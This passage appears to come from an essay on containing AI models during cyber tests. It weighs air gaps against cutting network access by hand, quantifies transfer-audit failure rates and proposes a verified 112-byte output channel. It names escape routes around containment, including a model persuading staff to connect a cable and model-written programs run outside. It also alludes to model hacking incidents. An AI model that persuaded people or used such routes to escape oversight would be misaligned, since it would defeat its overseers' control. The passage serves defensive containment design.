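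An air gap is a passive protection, like keeping the nuclear material out of early weapons, and it is inconvenient for similar reasons. Staff would have to work on site and copy in every software package in advance.

Sealing models off could also make the tests less informative about what the models can do, as some security experts argue in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). An offline copy of the internet would help with some tasks, but it can't reproduce every live service that a model might use or attack.

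Jessica Ji of Georgetown suggested to Gold that companies should at least be able to cut a model's network access by hand during risky tests. This is less demanding than an air gap, but somebody has to decide to cut access in time. OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after June's alert.

An air gap still leaves routes that involve people. A technician may connect the wrong cable, or a model may persuade someone to do it a favour. Maintenance involves bringing in updates and removing faulty equipment. The model's outputs also have to leave the room for the test to be useful. An air gap does not contain a program written by the model if an engineer takes the program home and runs it on a connected computer.

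The specialists who called for air gaps gave no failure rate for any of these routes. A developer could start to measure one by counting and auditing transfers in and out. By the rule of three, 3,000 audited transfers without a violation would support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 per transfer. But with ten transfers a day, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would give a 97% chance of at least one violation in a year, so the developer would also have to make fewer transfers.

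Formal proof could most easily support a number for outputs. The results of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, recorded only as pass or fail, fit into 898 bits, or about 112 bytes. A simple device that released only those bits would be a good candidate for formal verification, and 112 bytes leave little room for a working program. The drawback is that researchers would have to read the transcripts inside the sealed facility. Anthropic found its incidents through transcripts.
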